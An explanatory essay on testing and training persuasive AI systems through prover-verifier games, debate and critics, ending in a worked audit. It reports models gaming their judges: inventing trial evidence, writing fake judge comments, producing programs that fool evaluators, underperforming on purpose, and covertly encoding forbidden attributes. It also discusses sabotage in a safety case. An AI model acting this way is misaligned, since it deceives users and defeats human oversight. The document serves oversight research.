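A verifier can reach the right verdict from evidence that doesn't support it. Suppose a prover shows a verifier one piece of each photograph, and the verifier has to say whether the photograph shows a boat or an island. Every photograph contains both sea and sky, so the prover can show sea whenever there is a boat and sky whenever there is an island. The verifier will always be right because the prover's choice of piece gives away the answer, even though neither sea nor sky is evidence of a boat or an island.

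*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by adding a deceiver. Merlin chooses pieces that help the verifier, Arthur, while Morgana chooses pieces that mislead him. Arthur doesn't know who sent a piece, and may answer "Don't know!" In the example, Morgana can show Arthur the sky in a photograph of a boat. Arthur therefore has to stop relying on sea and sky, and Merlin has to show the boat or the island.

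They tested this on census records by training the system to accept only men, while penalising Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin learned to signal sex in code by showing education for men and working hours for women. With Morgana, Merlin went back to revealing sex directly. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance, so the system could no longer discriminate effectively while hiding that it was doing so.

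Wäldchen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how informative Merlin's evidence is. They measure this by its precision: the chance that another case containing the same piece of evidence belongs to the same class. If both classes are equally common, the average precision is at least

1 − *ε*ₑ − *kε*ₛ / (1 − *ε*ₑ + *kε*ₛ), where *k* = *κ*/*α*

Here *ε*ₑ is how often Merlin fails to get the correct answer accepted, and *ε*ₛ is how often Morgana gets the wrong one accepted, each taken from the class where it is higher. A tester can measure both. *α* compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's at finding the pieces that Merlin uses, and is 1 if they are equally good. The asymmetric feature correlation, *κ*, is large if some group of features is spread over many cases in one class but packed into a few cases in the other.

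If Merlin fails 5% of the time and Morgana succeeds 2% of the time, the limit depends heavily on *κ* and *α*:

| *κ* | *α* | Precision is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 93% |
| 6 | 1 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 78% |
| 50 | 1 | 44% |

Evidence with a precision of 50% is useless when there are two equally common classes, so the last row guarantees nothing.

An artificial example shows how uninformative evidence can pass the test. One class has six pictures with a different fish in each, and a seventh picture with six different fruits. The other class has six pictures with one of those fruits in each, and a seventh with all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so seeing a particular one is no evidence of the class. But Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur will be right about 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can fool him only on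 the two pictures with six objects. With 100 kinds of fish and 100 kinds of fruit, Merlin would succeed and Morgana would fail 99% of the time, though each fish or fruit would still give Arthur no information about the class.

Wäldchen and colleagues can't currently confirm that *κ* is small for a real dataset. They suspect that even where it is large, Merlin would struggle to find the features to exploit. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the lower bound they calculated by assuming that *κ* and *α* didn't weaken it.

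### Asking more than once

A verifier can make deception harder by asking several questions. If a false claim slips through one round with probability *q*, and the rounds are independent, it survives *T* rounds with probability

*q* × *q* × … × *q* = *q*ᵀ

With *q* = 0.5 and *T* = 5, this is 1/32, or about 3%. If an honest prover always passes, surviving five rounds has a likelihood ratio of 32. But if a true claim has a 2% chance of failing each round by mistake, it survives five rounds only 90% of the time and twenty rounds 67% of the time.

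The formula breaks down if the rounds are not independent. Suppose half of all false claims slip through the first round, but for different reasons:

| False claims the verifier can never catch | Chance that another false claim slips through a round | Survive 1 round | Survive 5 rounds | Survive 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 50% | 21% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

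A tester who measured only the first round could not tell these cases apart. The false claims that survive each round are the ones the verifier is worst at catching, so later rounds catch fewer of them. A prover can make this worse by steering the conversation towards questions it can answer.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* replaces independence with a condition that a tester can sometimes guarantee. The chance that a false claim passes must be at most *q* in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Random checks can meet this condition. For example, to check whether two large tables of numbers multiply to give a third, a tester can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones. If the product is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. The prover can't predict a new random column, so five checks miss a wrong product at most about 3% of the time.

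People also make mistakes when checking. If a person does a check correctly with probability *c*, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). In the paper's example, five of these random checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the tables in full would be an exact test, but the person might make an error in it 6.2% of the time. The paper assumes these error rates, since no people took part.

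The verifier can also ask follow-up questions about anything suspicious, as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random. If half the checks are random and the other half catch nothing, *q* rises from 50% to 75%, and it takes 12 rounds instead of five to reach about 3%.

Random checks are much weaker when errors are rare. Suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, but it breaks one. An organiser who checks a requirement at random has a 1% chance of picking the broken one. If the organiser does 90% of checks correctly, it takes more than 300 checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%.

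### Questions beyond the verifier's competence

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, used a similar exchange with existing language models, without further training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. In each of up to 12 rounds, the verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. An answer passes if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

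They used two sets of questions: 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and 513 harder ones from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports how often the provers' first answers passed:

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Correct answers that passed | Wrong answers that passed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
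| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |

Haiku was a useful verifier on the science questions, but on the harder ones it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. The difference could be due to chance, but Haiku's approval was not good evidence that an answer was right. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess.

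The figure of 4.5 for Sonnet and Haiku is uncertain. *Trust but Verify* reports that 77% of this pair's answers passed and that 84.2% of those were right, compared with 52.2% of the others. These figures imply a ratio of only about 1.6.

Sedoc and colleagues found the collapse on the harder questions by comparing how often accepted and rejected answers were right, which requires knowing the correct answers. Yet they describe the collapse as a warning sign that can be used without that knowledge. Someone who used Haiku on new questions would see only that it accepted some answers and rejected others, as usual.

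In another test, the researchers gave Sonnet the correct answers to the science questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, which was not significantly more. Both rates are lower than the 15% of Sonnet's own mistakes that Haiku accepted. Those mistakes were probably on harder questions, where Haiku was also more likely to be wrong, whereas the deliberate lies covered every question. A test that uses only deliberate lies may therefore underestimate how often a verifier will accept honest mistakes.

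### Deceivers that training did not produce

Prover-verifier training shows only that a verifier can resist the deceptive provers it has been tested against. If 1,000 attempts by a sneaky prover all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that this prover succeeds less than about 0.3% of the time on similar questions, but another prover might find a trick that works every time. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier may accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

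Kirchner and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by training new sneaky provers against each verifier, using three different rewards. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all these attacks after the first round of training, at least for the 8,000 steps each attack lasted. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round. But the new provers came from the same family of models as the original prover, and the researchers call their tests "far from complete".

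A verifier with a good average score can also fail every time on particular claims. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove that the link between equilibrium and soundness in Anil and colleagues' game can fail when the players have a wider choice of strategies. In their own version, the players exchange several messages and the score depends on the claim the verifier handles worst. They prove that the equilibria of this game correspond to valid proof systems, but finding an equilibrium is difficult, and their experiments only approximate one.

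In one training game, GPT-4o tried to convince the smaller GPT-4o-mini that computer programs were correct, including some with a deliberately inserted bug. The best versions of the game made the verifier about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. However, a change to the training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so some of the original gain may have come from the training method rather than the game. The researchers also ran each case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time. Most versions of the game produced fewer of these than training alone, but none eliminated them.

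Before relying on a trained verifier, a tester should freeze it and train new deceivers against it, using more computing power, different rewards and, if possible, a different model family. The tester should report how much training each deceiver needed to succeed, since a verifier fooled after 100 steps is much weaker than one fooled only after 8,000. Kirchner and colleagues suggest reusing the deceivers' subtly flawed solutions to train AI critics. But Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful models to mislead a verifier could also make them better at manipulating people.

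## Using the tests as training rewards, and how models game them

Prover-verifier training uses persuaders to improve a judge. A developer can also train the persuader, using a judge to reward it for passing the tests in the earlier sections. The risk is Goodharting, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, where optimising a measure makes it stop tracking what it was meant to measure.

### Training on persuasion alone

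Wei and colleagues studied training with a reward that includes no test for truth. They trained two small language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to act as prosecutors in historical Old Bailey trials. The prosecutor had a list of the evidence and three turns to persuade a larger model acting as the juror. They told the juror that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that whatever it revealed was true. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the rise in the juror's probability of guilt.

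One version of the juror was stubborn and began only 10% sure of guilt. Before training, the smaller model raised this by 49 points and the larger one by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86, which left the juror about 96% sure on average. Invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained model cited surveillance video from a pub, although the court's records end in 1913, before such video existed.

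The trained model invented evidence more often when the juror was more sceptical. It did so in 73% of trials with a juror who began at 50%, and in nearly all trials with the more sceptical juror. The habit also spread to tasks the models hadn't trained on, where they tried to persuade a buyer to view a house or advised a patient about nutrition.

The strategies most strongly associated with a higher belief in guilt included inventing evidence, distorting it and telling the juror what probability to hold. Logical argument was also associated with a higher belief, and the reward did not distinguish it from these strategies. Some of the inventions were not deliberate lies, since the models also got worse during training at recognising their own inventions as false. Teaching the models to recognise their inventions made them almost perfect at it, but they kept using about as many misleading and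 coercive strategies.

Telling the models which strategies to avoid and giving them practice on clean examples helped at first, but much of the benefit wore off as the models trained for persuasion. A penalty of 0.3 for each misleading or coercive strategy worked better. The best trade-off came from combining the penalty and the instructions with clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. This cut the number of such strategies by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, while the models' effect on the juror's belief still grew by 31% and 49%, respectively. However, the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, and distortion is the greater problem for anyone trying to find out what is true.

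Developers can get similar results without meaning to reward persuasion. In 2024 Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs. They rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because their human evaluators usually checked a program by running two or three simple tests of their own. After training, the evaluators approved 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

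### Rewarding the truth advantage

A developer who knows the right answers to the training questions might try to fix this by using a both-sides test as the reward:

reward = *a* − *λb*

As before, *a* and *b* are the success rates with true and false answers, and *λ* is a weight that the developer chooses. The reward is positive only if the likelihood ratio *a*/*b* is greater than *λ*. If *λ* is 2, a persuader that succeeds 80% of the time with true answers and 70% with false ones gets a reward of −0.6, which is lower than the 0 it would get for convincing nobody.

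If *λ* is 1, the reward is the truth advantage. But a single model that argues both sides can raise it by arguing badly for false answers:

| Persuader | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 70% | 0.1 |
| After learning to lose with false answers | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| The same trained model, if it tries to win with false answers | 80% | 70% | 0.1 |

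The model might argue badly for the false side by leaving out its best evidence or making an obvious mistake. The judge is no better at spotting falsehoods, so the model can still mislead it as often as before if it tries. The measured likelihood ratio is now 4, but it is only 1.1 when the model does its best on both sides.

Users would still benefit from a model that never tried its hardest to defend a falsehood, but only when the model knows which answer is false. Suppose it is mistaken about 10% of the questions. On those, it argues badly for the truth and as well as it can for the falsehood, so it convinces the judge of 20% of the true answers and 70% of the false ones. For these questions, the judge's agreement is evidence against the answer. Over all the questions, the success rates are 74% and 25%, which still gives a reward of 0.49.

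Telling the model to try equally hard on both sides may not help, because training can override instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some models to give wrong answers to mathematics problems. Training for the judge's approval soon overrode that instruction, and the models reached about the same peak accuracy as those given ordinary instructions.

### Giving the other side its own reward

A developer can remove the incentive to lose by giving the false side to an opponent that is rewarded for winning. The opponent can be the same model in a different role, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where one model played both the solver and the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always added up to 1, so the model couldn't increase its total reward by losing on purpose.

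These experiments, published in August 2026, provide the best evidence so far that debate works as a training method. The researchers trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure results, except in one comparison where they based the reward on those answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
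|---|---|
| Judge's approval, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's approval, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge's approval and the correct answers. Accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, but it then stayed near its peak instead of falling as training continued. This is valuable when nobody knows the correct answers, because a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

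Without a critic, the solver learned to write fake comments from the judge or a critic in its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60%, it did this almost always.

Training with an opponent also has drawbacks. Only half of each batch of examples was used to train the model to solve problems, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so the model took longer to reach peak accuracy. Even with a word limit, the critic sometimes objected to trivial ambiguities in a problem's wording. An opponent that gets good at misleading judges could also be dangerous outside training.

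Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who used debate to train models on easier mathematics problems. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to sway the judge with harsh, baseless objections. Sometimes it began by agreeing with a solution and attacked it only in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solver kept improving, apparently because correct solutions still had the best chance of being accepted. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants better answers, but not to one who needs to rely on the judge's verdicts. The experiments used different models, problems and rules, so it isn't clear why the judge stayed more reliable in one than in the other.

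Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found another benefit of having an opponent. As training went on, debaters used more evidence from the text, while consultants used less. The debaters' new strategies also worked better than the consultants' on a judge not used in training.

Rewarding a critic for the truth is difficult. Kenton and colleagues trained one version of their critic to lead the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not the solution was right. This version improved slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when it didn't have to convince anyone.

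### Gaming the other tests

A persuader that trains against the same critic for long enough can learn what the critic misses. Suppose a critic catches 90% of arithmetic errors but only 10% of arguments that overlook a possible case. If the two kinds of flaw are equally common, it catches half of the flawed arguments. Training then teaches the persuader to avoid arithmetic errors, until nine in ten of its flawed arguments overlook a case. The same critic now catches only 18% of the flawed arguments. If 30% of arguments are flawed both before and after this training, and the critic never rejects a sound one, the share of accepted arguments that are flawed rises from 18% to 26%.

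The critic therefore has to keep learning too. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than using no critic, and sometimes worse.

A reward for beliefs that survive further inquiry can lead the persuader to discourage inquiry. Suppose the persuader convinces 100 people of a falsehood. If 80 of them look it up and three quarters of those change their minds, 40 still believe it. But if the persuader also says the matter is too simple to be worth checking, perhaps only 20 look it up and 15 change their minds, leaving 85 believers. The survival rate more than doubles, even though the same share of those who check change their minds.

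The tester can prevent this by requiring everyone to read the evidence, and can separately measure how many people would have looked it up by choice. The persuader can still discredit the sources in advance, for instance by warning that officials will deny the claim. A persuader that talks to the same people repeatedly has another reason to keep them from checking. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI with a record of wrong answers lost much of its influence only when people learned the right answers.

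A persuader can make a belief last by tying it to the believer's identity or by repeating it. For example, it could present a false claim about diet as something all serious runners know, so that giving up the claim feels like leaving the group. Suppose people keep 60% of true beliefs and 20% of false ones for two months, so that persistence favors truth by a likelihood ratio of 3. If appeals to identity raise both rates to 80%, beliefs last longer but their persistence is no longer evidence of truth. If training instead rewards the difference between the two rates, the persuader can increase it by making its false arguments easy to forget.

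A penalty on bad strategies may miss these appeals. On the list that Wei and colleagues used, group pressure against a person's will is coercive, but appeals to loyalty, time pressure and telling people what they already believe are acceptable. Training would also be very slow if each reward took two months, so a developer would probably train on a prediction of which beliefs will last. The model could then learn to exploit errors in the prediction.

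Using more judges changes which weaknesses are worth exploiting. Suppose one trick convinces judge A 90% of the time and other judges 30% of the time, while a second trick convinces every judge 60% of the time. A persuader facing only judge A does best with the first trick. If it must convince judge A and two others, and their verdicts are independent, the first trick succeeds 8% of the time and the second 22%. Rewarding unanimous agreement therefore trains the model to exploit biases that all the judges share.

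People do share such biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic such as padding, needless jargon or fallacies. These tactics moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect. Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used the tactic, and 48% of them chose that side, compared with 63% of the others.

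The researchers told the models which tactics to use, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce those tactics. They also kept only debates in which the tactic had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. This selection may have made the effect larger than usual, but it suggests that a persuader could use AI judges to find tactics that work on people.

Switching to a new AI judge might not reveal the problem. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes persuaders whose skills carried over to AI listeners they hadn't trained with. AI judges also can't stand in for people. According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind agreed only slightly with whether real people had changed theirs. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility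 and less to novelty and emotional engagement.

### Reward, filter or held-out audit

How quickly a model games a test depends on what the developer does with the results. If the test is a reward, every result changes the model. If it is a filter, the developer uses the results only to choose among answers or finished models. In a held-out audit, people use the results to make decisions, but not for training or selection.

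Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a trick that always gets the highest score on the test, and no other answer scores as highly.

| Use of the test | Chance that the final answer contains the trick |
|---|---|
| Audit of a single answer | 1% |
| Filter that picks the best of 20 answers | 18% |
| Filter that picks the best of 100 answers | 63% |
| Reward, after enough training | Close to 100% |

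Filtering candidates with a test can find only tricks that the model already produces, and it finds more of them as the number of candidates grows. Using the test as a training reward makes these tricks more common, and the model can build on them during training to discover others.

*Debate with self play best of n optimization* shows that a weak judge can favour wrong answers even when its approval is only used to filter them. On a set of programming questions, picking the judge's favourite of up to 20 answers raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, even without optimising the critic, which seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a fixed critic didn't help. But a filter handles each question separately, so it can't teach a model a trick that works on all of them, as training can. A protocol that works for filtering may therefore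 still fail as a training reward.

Using the tests only as an audit puts the least pressure on a model to game them, but the audit becomes a filter if the developer keeps changing the model until it passes. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the developer audits 20 versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The developer should record every attempt and use new questions after a failure.

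The audit should also use a different judge from the one that provided the reward. Wei and colleagues used the same AI model to detect the bad strategies they penalized and to measure how well the penalty worked, so a model that had learned to hide its strategies from this detector would have seemed to improve. They also had people check the detector's verdicts on 30 transcripts, some from models trained with the penalty, and the people and the detector agreed 95% of the time. That makes a large error less likely, but 30 transcripts are too few to rule out rarer tricks.

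A developer could base the reward on debates before one AI judge and use a judge from another model family as the filter. For the audit, people could judge a both-sides test on questions the developer had never used, with a separately trained opponent arguing for the false answers.

### Signs that a model has gamed a test

The clearest sign of gaming is that the model's reward keeps rising while its accuracy on questions with known answers stays flat or falls. The developer needs to set some of these questions aside to check for this, even if most of the training questions have no known answers. Accuracy can also hide a problem, as it did in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, so the developer should separately track how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

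Transcripts may show signs that a model is gaming the tests. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Other warning signs are text that addresses or imitates the judge, critiques that grow steadily longer, and critics that stop conceding when a solution is correct.

If the persuader's success with false answers drops suddenly, it may be arguing for them less well than it can. To check, the developer can briefly train a copy of the model, rewarding it only for winning with false answers. If the copy's success rises from 20% to 70%, most of the earlier advantage for true answers came from the model underperforming on false ones.

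Some checks that seem reasonable can fail. Wen and colleagues' evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain why they approved more wrong programs. The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had identified flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the misleading programs that ordinary training had produced. Developers can't rely on reading a few examples themselves either, because an answer that fools the evaluators may fool developers too.

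## Applying test results to questions with no known answer

A both-sides test needs questions whose answers the tester already knows, but people want to know whether to believe a persuader about questions that nobody has settled. The tester can't count how many false answers the judge accepts on those questions, so the tester has to measure the likelihood ratio on questions with known answers and argue that it also applies to the unsettled ones.

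### What has to be similar

The tester can correct for some differences between the test questions and the new ones. Suppose judges accept 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones when they can check a source, but 60% and 50% when they can't. If 80% of the test questions come with a source, the overall rates are 76% and 26%, a ratio of 2.9. If only 20% of the new questions come with one, the tester should expect rates of 64% and 44%, a ratio of about 1.5. This difference matters for the experiments with hidden stories, because questions such as whether a new material will still be safe in 50 years have no passage to quote, and 13 of the 16 human judges who told Khan and colleagues how they had decided said they relied mostly on quotations.

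Correcting for what the persuader knows is harder. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argued more persuasively for views they already held. A capable model usually believes the right answer to a settled question, so true answers may have an advantage on such questions because the model believes them. Suppose a model convinces judges of 70% of the answers it believes and 50% of those it doesn't, whether or not they are true. If it knows 95% of the test answers, it will convince judges of true answers 1.35 times as often as false ones. If its opinions on open questions are right only 60% of the time, the ratio on those questions will be 1.07.

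In the test, the persuader should also choose its side the same way it will in use. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, some consultants picked their own answer, as an ordinary adviser does. AI judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had picked the right answer or the wrong one, so the likelihood ratio was about 1. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges recognised wrong choices much more often and did only slightly worse on right ones.

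The two conditions Elasky and colleagues found for a useful critic can also change. A tester can see whether judges check the critic's objections on new questions, but can't measure whether the critic is still better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. They also note that every oversight procedure in earlier research by Engels and colleagues worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Kenton and colleagues warn that results for value judgments and questions with ambiguous answers may differ from those for their mathematics problems. Users can't easily make up for a poor match between the test questions and the new ones through experience either, since people in a study by Jones and colleagues adjusted to an AI's reliability only when they learned the right answers.

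### Hidden texts and expert graders

Hiding a text from the judge is the easiest way to imitate an unanswered question, but it takes away only information. A judge who would understand the missing passage at once is in a better position than one who couldn't follow the argument even with every fact available, so these tests probably make judges look too reliable.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, for tasks that experts can do and other people can't. The AI system's ability lies between that of the two groups. Non-experts work with the system, without expert help, until they think its answers are reliable, and the experts then grade the results. The goal is a method that non-experts can get right on the first attempt, so that it can still work when no expert can grade the results.

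In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version with an early chat model, using existing answer keys instead of expert graders. Participants answered specialised exam questions, and questions about 5,000-word stories with a five-minute limit.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
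| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model helped people close more than half the gap between their own scores and the experts'. But participants saw the right answer after each question, which nobody could show them in real use. This may not have mattered much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants in each group for doing too well alone, which may have made the model look more helpful than it would be to a typical group. People also couldn't reliably tell when they had succeeded. When the group's combined confidence in an exam answer was 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time.

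*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same idea to users who lack the expertise to specify or check software, and has experts assess how close the result comes to what the user wanted. In both cases, experts can answer the questions, and the tester treats any mistakes they make as the truth. For example, geologists grading a debate on continental drift in 1926 would mostly have marked the correct side as mistaken.

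### Questions that resolve later

Forecasting questions resemble the questions people actually want to ask, because neither the persuader nor the tester knows the answer when the question is asked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal test as collecting predictions about future events and scoring them as the events happen.

Testers often save time by using past events and asking the model to ignore what happened next, but the questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a tester in 2026 writes questions that someone could have asked in 2024, including whether divers will find a certain shipwreck by 2030. If the tester already has an answer, it must be yes, because nobody can confirm a no until 2030. The paper recommends using only questions for which the tester could have confirmed any possible answer by the time of the test. Search results can also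 reveal outcomes, even when the tester restricts them by date.

A forecast can also be wrong because of bad luck rather than poor judgment. If today's evidence makes one outcome only 70% likely, even a perfect judge will back the wrong outcome 30% of the time, and the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 2.3. Events that resolve within months may differ from those that take decades.

### Planted errors

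A tester who plants an error in a document knows that it is there, even if nobody knows whether the document's conclusion is true. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Litvak didn't measure how often the systems objected to something that was correct, so the results provide only one of the two rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

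Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 papers. They also gave the AI reviewers clean copies of the papers, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Their own system, which looks up cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning it caught 53%, and three other systems caught 58% to 60%, perhaps because the models had learned more of that literature in training. A tester who had studied only astrophysics would have wrongly expected the system to lead in machine learning too.

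Planted errors can also be harder or easier to find than natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss. People found these harder to spot than a set of natural bugs, but someone had already caught all the natural ones. Neither set represents the bugs that nobody has noticed. In software testing, *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* reports that faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones, while faults generated by a program that makes small changes to the code resemble real ones. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, by Just and colleagues, reports that tests which caught more artificial faults also tended to catch more of 357 real ones. These findings may not carry over to arguments, for which nobody has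 a comparable collection of real flaws.

The tester should also plant both errors that lead to conclusions the judges expect and errors that lead to conclusions they don't. *There must be an error here!* (2025) found that people were more likely to catch a coding error if it produced an unexpected result. If most of the planted errors lead to unexpected conclusions, the test will overestimate how well judges catch errors that support what they already believe.

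### How a safety case would use the results

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why the evidence shows that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI system to do AI research in an offline data centre. The danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains it through debate to be honest, and then has to defend four claims:

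| Claim | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can | Little further gain from training, and a guarantee that the system isn't avoiding strategies that would win |
| A system that debates this well is nearly always right | Proof that a short debate gives the same result as examining every possible argument, and trials showing that human judges are reliable |
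| Its error rate stays low in use | Evidence that the company keeps training it on its actual work |
| A few errors can't cause serious harm | Analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

The first claim has a major gap, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a system isn't holding back in training to avoid reinforcing certain behavior. Both-sides trials are relevant to the second claim. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. Judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but training would reward the system for exploiting a systematic bias.

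The third claim concerns the gap between training and deployment. The system may meet new kinds of questions, or may have behaved well only because it was in training. The company therefore has the system debate each answer and action during deployment, and regularly retrains it on the results. This keeps rewarding the system for persuading the judges, which helps only if the judges are also reliable on the new questions.

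The fourth claim shows how much can depend on that. Suppose the system takes 200 actions before the company resets it, and sabotage requires at least ten bad ones. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of ten or more bad actions is less than 1 in 20,000. If the rate is really 5%, because the judges are worst at these questions, the chance is more than 50%.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". It also covers only uses where no single error would be disastrous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that such safety cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it, whereas older safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. On that view, the company should repeat the trials whenever the system, its judges or its questions change.

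### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A research funder is considering an AI system that reads nutrition studies and argues that their findings will hold up in a large trial. The funder's grant officers, who aren't nutrition scientists, decide whether to accept each argument. In the past, 30% of the findings proposed for a large trial have held up. A trial costs £3 million and is worth £5 million if the finding holds up and nothing if it doesn't, so the funder should pay for a trial only if the finding is more than 60% likely to hold up.

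The tester collects 200 findings that large trials settled after the system's training data ended, and half of the findings held up. The system argues for all 200, as it will in use, so it defends a false finding half the time. Another 40 findings are being tested in trials that will report within nine months.

Published studies give a rough idea of the time needed. Judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiments took about 11 minutes per session, and programmers in McAleese and colleagues' study took a median of about 50 minutes to write one critique. Here an AI writes the critiques, and an officer spends 12 minutes on an argument and 20 on a rebuttal.

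| Step | Sessions | Judge-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Try the critic on 30 arguments with planted errors and 30 sound ones | 60 rebuttals | 20 |
| 2. Run the whole procedure on the 40 unsettled findings and wait for the results | 80 arguments, 18 rebuttals | 22 |
| 3. Have an officer judge the settled findings | 200 arguments | 40 |
| 4. Have the critic attack whatever the officer accepted | 96 rebuttals | 32 |
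| 5. Have a second officer judge the original arguments independently | 200 arguments | 40 |
| **Total** | | **154** |

The critic goes first because the rebuttals would be pointless if it couldn't find errors. It leads officers to reject 21 of the 30 flawed arguments and 3 of the 30 sound ones, so the tester continues. The unsettled findings come next because their results take longest to arrive. The settled findings then give these results:

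| A claim counts as accepted if | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Likelihood ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
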